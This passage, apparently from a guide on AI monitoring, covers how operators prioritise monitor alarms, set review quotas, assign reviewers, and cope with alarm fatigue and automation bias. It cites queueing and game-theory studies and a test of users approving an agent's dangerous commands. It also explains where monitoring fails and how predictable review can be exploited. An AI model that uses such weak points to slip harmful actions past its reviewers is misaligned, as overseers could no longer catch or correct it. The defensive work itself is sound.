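Queueing theory has a similar rule, the *cμ-rule*, which reviews cases in descending order of c × μ. Here c is the harm a case does per unit of time while it waits, and μ is the number of such cases a reviewer can finish in that time. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* that this order is optimal if each case does harm at a known, constant rate until someone reviews it. When cases may leave the queue before anyone reads them, a related rule ranks them by the harm they are still expected to do.

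Social media companies use versions of both rules. Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, list three ways that systems rank posts: by the probability that a post breaks the platform's rules, by that probability multiplied by the post's recent views, or by that probability multiplied by its predicted future views. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes review queues at Meta that rank posts by predicted views, predicted severity and review time. These are close to the terms of the formula above.

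### When severity is uncertain

The order in the table is fragile. The leak would come first if its chance of harm were just over 3% instead of 2%, or if its severity were just over 150 instead of 100. Few operators have enough harmful cases to tell a 2% chance of harm from a 3% chance.

Multiplying by a severity grade makes sense only if a 10 is ten times as bad as a 1. Grades from language models aren't guaranteed to meet this condition, and Apollo Research found that models grade the same failures differently.

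Ranking alarms by estimated severity favours overestimates, so random errors do not cancel out. Suppose that ten of 1,000 alarms have a true severity of 100 and the rest have a severity of 10. A monitor grades all ten correctly but also grades 50 of the others at 100. The 60 alarms graded 100 have an average true severity of 25, yet they would outrank any alarm correctly graded 50. The operator can correct for this by replacing each grade with the average severity that reviewers found in past alarms with that grade.

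Reviewers can resolve some uncertainty by waiting. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and reviewers can check one post per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period, and then it is equally likely to stop doing harm or to go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four. The expected harm is 15 units for a new video and 10 for a text post, so both standard rules review every new video and no text posts, which leaves 10 units of harm per period.

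It is better to let each video wait for one period and review it only if it goes viral. Each video then does 3 units of harm, and reviewers skip half of the text posts, which adds 5 on average. The total falls from 10 to 8.

For real queues, Gocmen and colleagues propose a simpler rule that caps each post's future views before predicting them, so that a small chance of enormous popularity cannot put a post at the top. In simulations using the real view histories of YouTube videos and invented probabilities of rule-breaking, it reduced views of rule-breaking posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing ranking rules. It matched the results of those ranking rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

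### Quotas for each type of alarm

Ranking all alarms by score in a single list can crowd out specialist monitors. If a general monitor gives hundreds of cases high scores and a monitor for leaked passwords rarely scores anything above the middle of its range, the day's top 300 may include no password alarms. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) notes that platforms may merge several classifiers' predictions into one "badness score", which works only if the predictions are calibrated.

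A quota protects the specialist monitor by reserving, say, 50 reviews a day for password alarms. If only 20 such alarms arrive, the remaining 30 reviews should go to the other queues so that they don't go unused while other alarms are unread.

Quotas are the right size when the last review in each queue prevents the same amount of harm. If the last review in one queue prevents 3 units of harm and the last in another prevents 1.5, moving one review from the second queue to the first prevents about 1.5 more units.

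Suppose the nth review of a file-deletion alarm averts 6 − n/50 units of harm, and the nth review of a password alarm averts 3 − n/100 units. Each value falls as n grows because reviewers read the most promising cases first.

| Deletion reviews | Password reviews | Value of last deletion review | Value of last password review | Total harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 3 | 1.5 | 1,013 |
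| 200 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1,050 |
| 250 | 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 1,013 |

Quotas do not have to be exact, since putting 50 of the 300 reviews in the wrong queue reduces the total by less than 4%. If some reviews take longer than others, the operator should compare the value of the last minute spent on each queue instead of the value of the last review.

A single list ranked by harm averted per minute of review reaches the same balance without quotas if its scores are right. Quotas protect against wrong scores. An operator can check the scores by comparing what reviewers found in the lowest-ranked cases they read from each queue, but this may take months because so few cases are harmful.

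### Duplicates and overflow

Forty alarms from one faulty script may need only one review. The operator can merge them and rank the group by its total expected harm divided by its review time.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, did something similar with alerts about staff who open patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The hospital's system logs about 1.8 million accesses on a working day and raises more than 30,000 alerts. The researchers removed repeat accesses, in which an employee opened the same patient's record again on the same day. These made up 79.5% of accesses in 28 days of data. One access can also set off several alerts. An employee who opens his wife's record may trigger both "same last name" and "same address", so the team treated that combination as one type of alert.

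In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) recommend merging related alerts before ranking them, but caution against merging too aggressively. Merging is risky because a reviewer who closes a group as harmless also closes any real attack inside it.

Even after merging, some alarms may go unread. Carrying them over to the next day helps only if quiet days follow busy ones. The operator should decide in advance what happens to any that reviewers still don't reach. They could expire, go to another automatic check, or lead to an automatic restriction on the account.

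The operator also learns nothing from alarms that nobody reviews. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that wrongly classifies a kind of case as safe may stop sending it to expert reviewers, and so never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their method treats any kind of case with few completed reviews as riskier than the results so far suggest, so more of those cases are sent for review.

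### When attackers can predict the order

Ranking alarms by expected harm assumes that attackers will not react to the ranking. If reviewers never reach a low-ranked type of alarm, an attacker who knows this can cause the type of harm that triggers it without any risk of review.

A small inspection game shows how to limit the damage. Each day brings 300 fraud alarms and 300 spam alarms, and reviewers can read 300 in total. An attacker gains 10 from a fraud that nobody reviews, 5 from spam that nobody reviews, and nothing if a reviewer reads the alarm. If reviewers read a random share x of the fraud alarms, they have time for a share 1 − x of the spam alarms. The attacker's expected gains are:

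fraud: 10 × (1 − x)

spam: 5 × x

The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the operator does best by making them equal. That gives x = 2/3 and a gain of 3.3 either way.

| Fraud alarms reviewed | Spam alarms reviewed | Gain from fraud | Gain from spam | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 67% | 33% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

A penalty for getting caught can deter attackers altogether. If an attacker loses 10 each time they are reviewed, fraud is no longer worthwhile once reviewers read half of the fraud alarms, and spam is no longer worthwhile once they read a third of the spam alarms. That takes only 250 reviews. Penalties work less well against attackers with little to lose.

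Attackers can be allowed to know the shares, but not which alarms reviewers will read. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that randomising does no better than the best fixed plan if attackers can see the result of the random draw before they act. Knowing only the probabilities does not give them that advantage. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) cites security research in which the defender has to announce the random policy.

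### Studies of alert prioritisation

Real systems produce many types of alert, and the number of each type changes from day to day. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) models the choice of which alerts to investigate first as a Stackelberg game, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker responds to it. The defender assigns probabilities to the possible orders of alert types, picks one order at random using those probabilities, and investigates every alert of the first type before starting on the next. The attacker knows the probabilities and chooses the most profitable attack. Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large problem quickly, and even ten alert types have about 3.6 million possible orders.

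Yan and colleagues added a cap on the number of reviews for each type of alert, which is a form of quota. They tested the method on seven types of hospital alert, averaging about 420 alerts a day in total. Investigating the types in order of harm did very poorly, because the simulated employees could predict which violations nobody would check. With random orders and well-chosen caps, investigating 90 alerts a day, less than a quarter of the daily average, deterred every simulated violation.

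The deterrence result depends on invented payoffs. The employee gained 10 to 27 units from a successful violation and lost 15 if caught. Yan and colleagues call these values ad hoc and say that in practice experts would have to supply them.

Both methods fix the order before any alerts arrive. Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to find a policy that reacts to the alerts that have come in. They tested it with Suricata, a widely available network intrusion detector, on recorded traffic scaled up to resemble a large network. The learned policy did 50% better than dividing investigations evenly among the alert types, and following Suricata's built-in priorities did worst.

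The alert counts help explain that last result. Two top-priority types produced about 48,000 false alerts every half-hour, so analysts with time for 1,000 investigations never reached the lower priorities. Four of the seven simulated attacks triggered only lower-priority alerts. Tong and colleagues also had analysts start by investigating every alert of the types that ordinary traffic never triggered. Any operator could copy this rule without solving a game.

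In a second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. The methods from the two earlier studies sometimes did worse than an even split, partly because they plan for a single period, while attackers can adapt over several.

### Attackers who do not optimise

These games assume that attackers know the review policy and calculate the best response to it. Few real attackers know so much, and accidents happen regardless of the policy. A policy designed for the ideal attacker can do worse against others. In the fraud and spam example, suppose 90% of attackers commit fraud whatever reviewers do. Reviewing every fraud alarm would leave attackers an average gain of 0.5, while the "optimal" shares would leave them 3.3. Reviewing only fraud is better on average unless at least two-thirds of attackers turn to spam.

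Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the fraud test. Against simulated attackers who chose the most valuable frauds they had the resources to commit, Yan and colleagues' method beat the learned policy by 8% when analysts had little time and by 13% when they had more. But when analysts had more time, an attacker who planned carefully could make that method perform nearly 18% worse. The learned policy was less sensitive to mistakes about how much effort attackers could make. Such mistakes reduced its performance by about 5% in the intrusion test and less than 10% in the fraud test.

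*Beyond Best Response* (2026) relaxes the assumption that attackers always choose the best option. It uses *quantal response*, in which attackers are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones.

An operator that expects mostly accidents and unsophisticated misuse can rank alarms by harm averted per minute of review and reserve a small share of reviews for randomly chosen alarms of every type. If it reviewed 90% of the fraud alarms and 10% of the spam alarms, attackers would gain 1.35 on average if 90% of them stuck to fraud, and 4.5 if they all switched to spam. The 4.5 is only slightly lower than the 5 they would gain if no spam alarms were reviewed, but 30 spam reviews a day give the operator a chance to notice the switch and change the shares.

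### Matching cases to reviewers

Reviewers differ in what they are good at, so the operator also has to decide who reads each alarm. Sending every case to the person most likely to judge it correctly fails if one reviewer is best at everything. Filling that reviewer's day first and then moving to the next best can also go wrong. Suppose each of two reviewers has time for one case:

| | Chance that Ana is right | Chance that Ben is right |
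|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | 95% | 90% |
| Data leak | 90% | 60% |

If the takeover comes first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the leak, and they make 1.55 correct judgements on average. Giving Ben the takeover and Ana the leak raises the average to 1.8.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns a whole batch of alerts to reviewers. A model trained on past decisions predicts how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case. A second program then finds the best assignment within each reviewer's daily capacity. Training requires only one reviewer's decision per case, which is what most teams have.

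Alves and colleagues tested the system on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it did significantly better than giving each alert to the best analyst with time left, and the sixth comparison was inconclusive. Real analysts may be less predictable than the simulated ones, whose errors followed a formula. Alves and colleagues also warn that skilled analysts may get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases to make the comparison fair.

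Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that the best assignment gives each case to the reviewer with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that reviewer's "shadow price", which reflects how scarce their time is. If Ana's shadow price is 10 percentage points and Ben's is zero, Ana's adjusted scores are 85% on the takeover and 80% on the leak, so Ben gets the takeover and Ana gets the leak.

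The system learns how accurate reviewers are as it works, and it raises the penalty for assigning cases to anyone who has received more than their share. It made fewer errors than random assignment in tests with classifiers, language models and a human who labelled images. Assigning 100 cases at a time worked slightly better than assigning them one by one, but very large batches did worse because the system learned from its results too late. In these tests, the system received the right answer immediately after each decision, which rarely happens in real safety reviews.

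Most of these methods treat a reviewer as equally accurate on the first and last cases of the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets accuracy change with the number of cases a person has handled, and sets upper and lower limits on how much work goes to people.

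## What the alarm load does to reviewers

An alarm helps only if the reviewer who reads it recognises the harm. Like the last stage of a cascade, reviewers have a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of their own. If they read every alarm:

end-to-end catch rate = rule's catch rate × reviewers' catch rate

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the flagged harmful cases as alarms increase, so a rule that flags more harmful cases can lead reviewers to find fewer of them. The next table illustrates this for a rule that adds the scores of two good, independent monitors. The rule's catch rates are calculated from the same normal distributions as before, but the reviewers' catch rates are assumed.

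| Rule's false-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Harmful alarms | Rule's catch rate | Reviewers' catch rate (assumed) | End-to-end catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 104 | 1 in 26 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.3% | 305 | 1 in 57 | 53% | 80% | 43% |
| 1% | 1,007 | 1 in 145 | 69% | 50% | 35% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rule flags 6.9 of the day's ten harmful cases, up from 5.3, but reviewers recognise only 3.5, down from 4.3. The lower threshold would be worthwhile only if reviewers still recognised about 62% of the harmful cases they read, which may be difficult when they have less than two minutes for each alarm.

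Few studies measure catch rates for working reviewers. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 analysts at a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Each analyst had half an hour to judge six real cases from the centre's records, two of which were attacks. Nine analysts recognised one attack and ten recognised the other, so 19 of the 24 judgements of attacks were correct (79%).

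That rate is close to the 80% in the table, but the test was easier than daily work in some ways. A third of the cases were attacks, the analysts knew that researchers would check their answers, and they stopped after 30 minutes. The sample is also so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 91%.

The analysts mistook a false alarm for a real one in five of 48 judgements, or about 10%. If reviewers made this mistake at the same rate with the example service's 300 daily false alarms, they would send about 30 harmless cases a day for further investigation, along with about four harmful ones, but the staffing estimate allowed for only five cases a day.

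A heavier load could lower the reviewers' catch rate. They may stop trusting the alarms, overlook harm because it is rare, lose concentration during a shift, or accept the monitor's verdict without checking it. These effects can occur together but have different remedies.

### Distrust after false alarms

Psychologists call the loss of trust that follows false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*, and Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in 1984. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises later laboratory tests in which researchers told people how reliable an alarm system was and counted how often they responded. People who were told that 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were real responded to roughly that share. Those who had no good way to check an alarm tended to respond to all of them or none.

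False alarms can also do more damage than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid helped them watch a simulated system for faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students respond less well when the aid raised an alarm and trust it less when it didn't, whereas misses seemed to affect only their trust in the aid when it raised no alarm.

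Reviewers of AI systems can usually check an alarm, since that is their job. Layman and Roden's own experiment is closer to this situation. They gave 51 people, recruited mostly through university computing courses and mailing lists, 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. In each, someone had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. Participants had a guide to innocent explanations, such as software that disguises a user's location, and decided whether to send each alarm to a senior analyst. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% for the other.

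| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in attacks escalated was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not confirm that false alarms make people miss more attacks. The second group saw only seven real attacks, which may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

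The base rate explains most of the fall in precision. People in the two groups judged about the same share of alarms correctly, 75% and 76%. If the second group had escalated real and false alarms at the same rates as the first, its precision would still have fallen to between 30% and 40%, because there were fewer real attacks to find. The second group also spent more than a third longer on each alarm, which is better evidence that false alarms burden reviewers. False alarms may therefore use up a review budget faster than we would expect from their number.

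### Misses when harm is rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when distrust plays no part. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

The prevalence of harmful cases in a reviewer's queue equals the precision of the rule that sends the alarms. In the first table, lowering the threshold so that the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1% reduces this prevalence from one in 26 to one in 145. The extra alarms add work and, by making harmful cases rarer in the queue, may also make them harder to spot.

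Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) says researchers have found it in both radiologists and American airport screeners. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed 30% of known cancers slipped into their normal work, but only 12% of cancers in a test where half of the images showed cancer.

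The results are less uniform for computer security. In Sawyer and Hancock's 2018 study, people detected a smaller share of malicious emails as those emails became rarer. Layman and Roden point out that this effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless, whereas their own experiment stopped at 86%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, about 98% of the alarms in the example service's queue are harmless, which is between those two levels. At a rate of 1%, more than 99% are harmless.

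A heavy alarm load can affect reviewers partly by changing how much evidence they want before they call something harmful. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave three radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years, and compared the results with the decisions other radiologists had made during ordinary screening.

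| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women correctly not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study, half with cancer | 81% | 67% |
| Study, half with cancer, with AI support | 75% | 86% |

Without AI support, the radiologists in the study found many more cancers than the original readers but also recalled many more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because the study used different readers, who knew that their decisions would not affect any patient and who lacked the earlier images and biopsy history available to the original readers.

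These experiments mostly measured searches that lasted seconds. A reviewer who spends six minutes on a transcript does more reasoning and less scanning, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The direction is probably the same for long agent sessions, where one harmful command may be hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones.

### Loss of attention over time

The problems of wartime radar operators prompted Norman Mackworth to study how attention declines during long watches. In his best-known test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four during the rest of a two-hour session.

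Mackworth's watchers had to notice a brief signal before it disappeared. A reviewer can reread a transcript, so a lapse of attention should matter less. But a reviewer who has closed the last 50 alarms as harmless may not bother to reread the next one.

Recent work suggests that lapses of attention and rare targets are closely related problems. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each completed 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

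People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which surprised the researchers. If they are right, a long run of harmless cases reduces accuracy largely by boring people. But the evidence depends on people's reports of their own thoughts, and the researchers did not control when anyone's mind wandered. People who sensed a mistake might also have been more likely to admit to being distracted. To reduce this risk, the experiment gave no feedback on errors.

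### Accepting the monitor's verdict

Distrust makes reviewers ignore a monitor, but they can also follow one when it is wrong, which is called *automation bias*. The last row of the mammogram table shows an example of automation bias. The same radiologists first read the images without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system's score and marks on suspicious areas. With the AI, they recalled 16 cancers they had missed the first time but missed 39 they had recalled, so the total fell from 307 to 284.

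When the AI system changed a reader's opinion, the change was almost always from suspicious to normal. The two radiologists who shared the first-reader role changed 66 readings to normal and only two to suspicious. The second reader changed 102 to normal and four to suspicious. Of the 168 readings changed to normal, 57 were of women with cancer. Readers gave up their suspicions more readily when the signs were subtle, such as distorted tissue, than when they were clear, such as calcium deposits.

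The AI system's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged only 36% of images in a set where half showed cancer. The radiologists moved towards that threshold, so they missed more cancers but also recalled far fewer healthy women. Their overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would call the AI support a success.

They also spent less time on each examination, 13 seconds instead of 21. Some of that could be practice, since everyone read without AI first. But a reviewer who sees that two of three monitors cleared a case may similarly check it less carefully. If the rule has already counted those two verdicts, a reviewer swayed by them counts them again and is no longer an independent check.

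### Alarms in hospitals

Intensive care units are an extreme example of alarm load. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in the 77 intensive care beds of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). They counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

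Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Many of the true alarms did not require action either. Excluding one unusual patient, 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, were true. Only 12 of those episodes, all life-threatening, lasted the 30 seconds that would warrant treatment.

A few sources caused much of the alarm load. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms the researchers checked, because the software had trouble reading that person's weak heart signal in most of the available leads. Another patient's monitors raised 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay, mainly because nobody adjusted the settings for a known, persistent heart condition.

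Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses reacted to them. They cite a 2010 death at another hospital, where staff did not recall hearing repeated low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Alarms also take time away from other care. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that responding to them takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

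Researchers have not established how much fatigue a given number of alarms causes, so an operator cannot look up the number at which reviewers start to fail. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that evidence for the size of the relationship is lacking and that there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. In a German survey of 70 nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against an effect, since the survey was small and counted working days instead of alarms.

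### Alarms in security operations centres

Security analysts' work is more like AI review, since they read records and decide whether someone meant harm. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

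The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most of those alarms were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", where the tool detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack that uses the same words.

The distinction may help explain a disagreement in the research. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by Kokulu and others, in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Some analysts may not call an alarm false if the tool correctly applied its rule, even though someone still has to read it. An AI operator can ask reviewers to record whether the monitor misclassified the case or correctly applied a rule that was too broad, because retraining fixes the first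 problem and changing the rule fixes the second.

Analysts in the interviews also distrusted tools that gave no reason for an alarm. One said that an inadequate description could leave them unable to confirm whether anything bad had happened. They had more confidence in alarms that combined several sources and that they had designed for their own network. These opinions are better evidence of what analysts dislike than of what makes them miss attacks.

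### A test of 1,053 people approving commands

Anthropic published a much larger test in August 2026, when it made Claude Code's auto mode the default. Without auto mode, the coding agent asks the user to approve actions, and users approve 97% of these requests. The company wanted to know whether users would notice a dangerous request.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

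The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped the command, so we can work out by subtraction how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

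An OR-rule combining the tester and the classifier would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, so adding a person to the classifier raises the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. An AND-rule would have caught 13%.

The testers were least useful on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands instead of six. Some commands may have been hard for both to detect.

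The testers also did worse later in a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Loss of attention, a habit of approving, or both could explain the drop. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

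The results also call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and published them to support a decision about it. The testers were approving their own agent's work on a task someone else had set, with nothing of their own at risk, and refusing a command would have interrupted that task. A dedicated reviewer has no such task to finish and is there to find harm. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers refused harmless ones.

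In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts recognised 79% of attacks, nearly six times the testers' rate. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause, but they suggest that people catch far less when they look at a case as part of another job than when they investigate it. If the example service's reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful cases they read, the summed score's 53% catch rate would fall to 7% after review.

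Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with its experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Many users also avoid approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

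### Fewer and better alarms

Raising precision is the most promising remedy because it addresses distrust, rarity and workload together, although much of the evidence for it is indirect. A second automatic stage can raise precision without lowering the rule's catch rate much. A higher threshold is simpler, but as the first table shows, it helps only until the additional harmful cases it misses outnumber the additional ones that less tired reviewers catch.

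The hospital data support the advice to plant operators to fix the most frequent alarms first. Changing two settings for the patient with 211 alarms an hour would have prevented many of those alarms without affecting other patients' monitoring. An AI operator that exempts a frequent source of false alarms should keep the exemption narrow, because exempting a whole customer would also hide any real attack from that customer's account.

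Grading alarms might help reviewers save their attention for the worst cases, but only if the grades are right. The monitors in Drew and colleagues' study already had four grades, from a repeating triple beep to a silent text message. The hospital had raised one type of heart-rhythm alarm from a silent message to a two-beep warning, even though treatment guidelines call for no action. That alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month, and about 95% of those were false.

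Grades worked better in the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. Only examinations with the highest of ten risk scores got a second reader (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). It is unclear how much the grades contributed, because the radiologists also had the AI system's marks on the images.

### Breaks and rotation

In Mackworth's experiments, people who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches kept their performance close to its starting level. This result is the classic argument for short shifts on monotonous tasks. The mind-wandering results make it plausible that breaks also help when targets are rare, but Dewis and colleagues did not test breaks.

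An operator could rotate reviewers between alarms and other work, such as follow-up investigations, and compare their performance before and after each switch. How long reviewers should read transcripts before switching is unknown. Half an hour suited people watching a clock, but a reviewer could finish only five six-minute reviews in that time, and switching tasks also takes time.

### Planted test cases

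Airport screening systems in many countries insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tell screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Authorities use these planted threats mainly to train screeners and check their performance. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted threats also help people find real targets.

Researchers had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block of 250 such displays, they added 50 trials with feedback. Some students got the added trials in one group halfway through the block, with a T in half of them. Others got them scattered through the block, with a T in every one. Both versions raised the share of real targets that students found, with no clear rise in false alarms.

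In further experiments, students who looked for both Ts and Os benefited mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted trials. Eye tracking showed that the planted trials drew attention towards shapes like the planted target but did not make people search more thoroughly. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from feedback alone.

Earlier work had similar but slightly less favourable results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. The only one that helped was showing bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues add that using an eye tracker to give real-time feedback about unsearched areas did not help either, and that studies of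 double reading have had mixed results.

For the example service, 28 planted cases a day would raise the harmful share of the queue from one in 57 to one in ten. They would take nearly three hours to read, or 9% of the team's time. If the team made room by dropping real alarms at random, it would still catch more of the real harmful cases as long as the planted ones raised reviewers' catch rate from 80% to more than about 88%. Dropping the lowest-scoring alarms instead would require a smaller gain. No experiment has shown that planted cases raise the catch rate on AI transcripts by that much, but the team can also use them to measure how well reviewers are doing.

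The planted cases should cover every kind of harm that matters. If they were all data leaks, reviewers might get better at spotting leaks but not sabotage. The planted cases also need to look real, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

Incentives could also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed across targets than when they were equal, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some security centres judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards speed whether or not they find the attacks.

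### Showing the reasons for a flag

Analysts ask for explanations, and there is some evidence that they need them. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 judgements but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those. Some just repeated the name of the alarm. One of the three weakest participants wrote that the action "was prevented, it is OK", a reason that would apply to almost any attack a security tool had blocked.

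Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database. The three strongest participants compared several fields and looked for related events. Neither confidence nor years of experience predicted good explanations. A monitor could save reviewers some of this searching by highlighting the transcript lines that raised its score and showing relevant background, such as whether the user had authorised the action.

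However, giving reviewers a reason can also lead them to accept a mistake. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists saw exactly where the AI system found something suspicious, and they still dismissed cancers that it did not flag. In the Swedish trial, radiologists read each examination before looking at the system's marks. Reviewers of AI systems could likewise examine the evidence and record a provisional judgement before seeing the monitors' scores. This takes a little longer, and no study has tested it for AI monitoring, but it gives the operator a record of how often reviewers changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the scores.

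## Testing the whole system and retuning it

An operator can use reviewers' verdicts to count its monitors' false alarms and trace their causes. It learns almost nothing from them about the cases the monitors clear, because nobody reads those. The operator finds out about a missed case only if the harm comes to light in some other way, such as a customer's complaint.

Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which cases ever get a correct answer. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, financial auditing and social media moderation.

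### How retraining can preserve a blind spot

Suppose reviewers confirm seven harmful cases a day and another three go unflagged. After 30 days, the operator retrains a monitor, labeling every case harmless unless reviewers confirmed it was harmful. The training data then contain 210 harmful cases with the right label and 90 with the wrong one. If most of those 90 are of the same kind, the monitor learns that this kind of case is safe.

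Training only on cases that reviewers have read avoids the wrong labels but can distort the data in another way. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, describe the mechanism for medical tests. In terms of reviews, it is:

odds of harm among reviewed cases = odds among all cases × (a / b)

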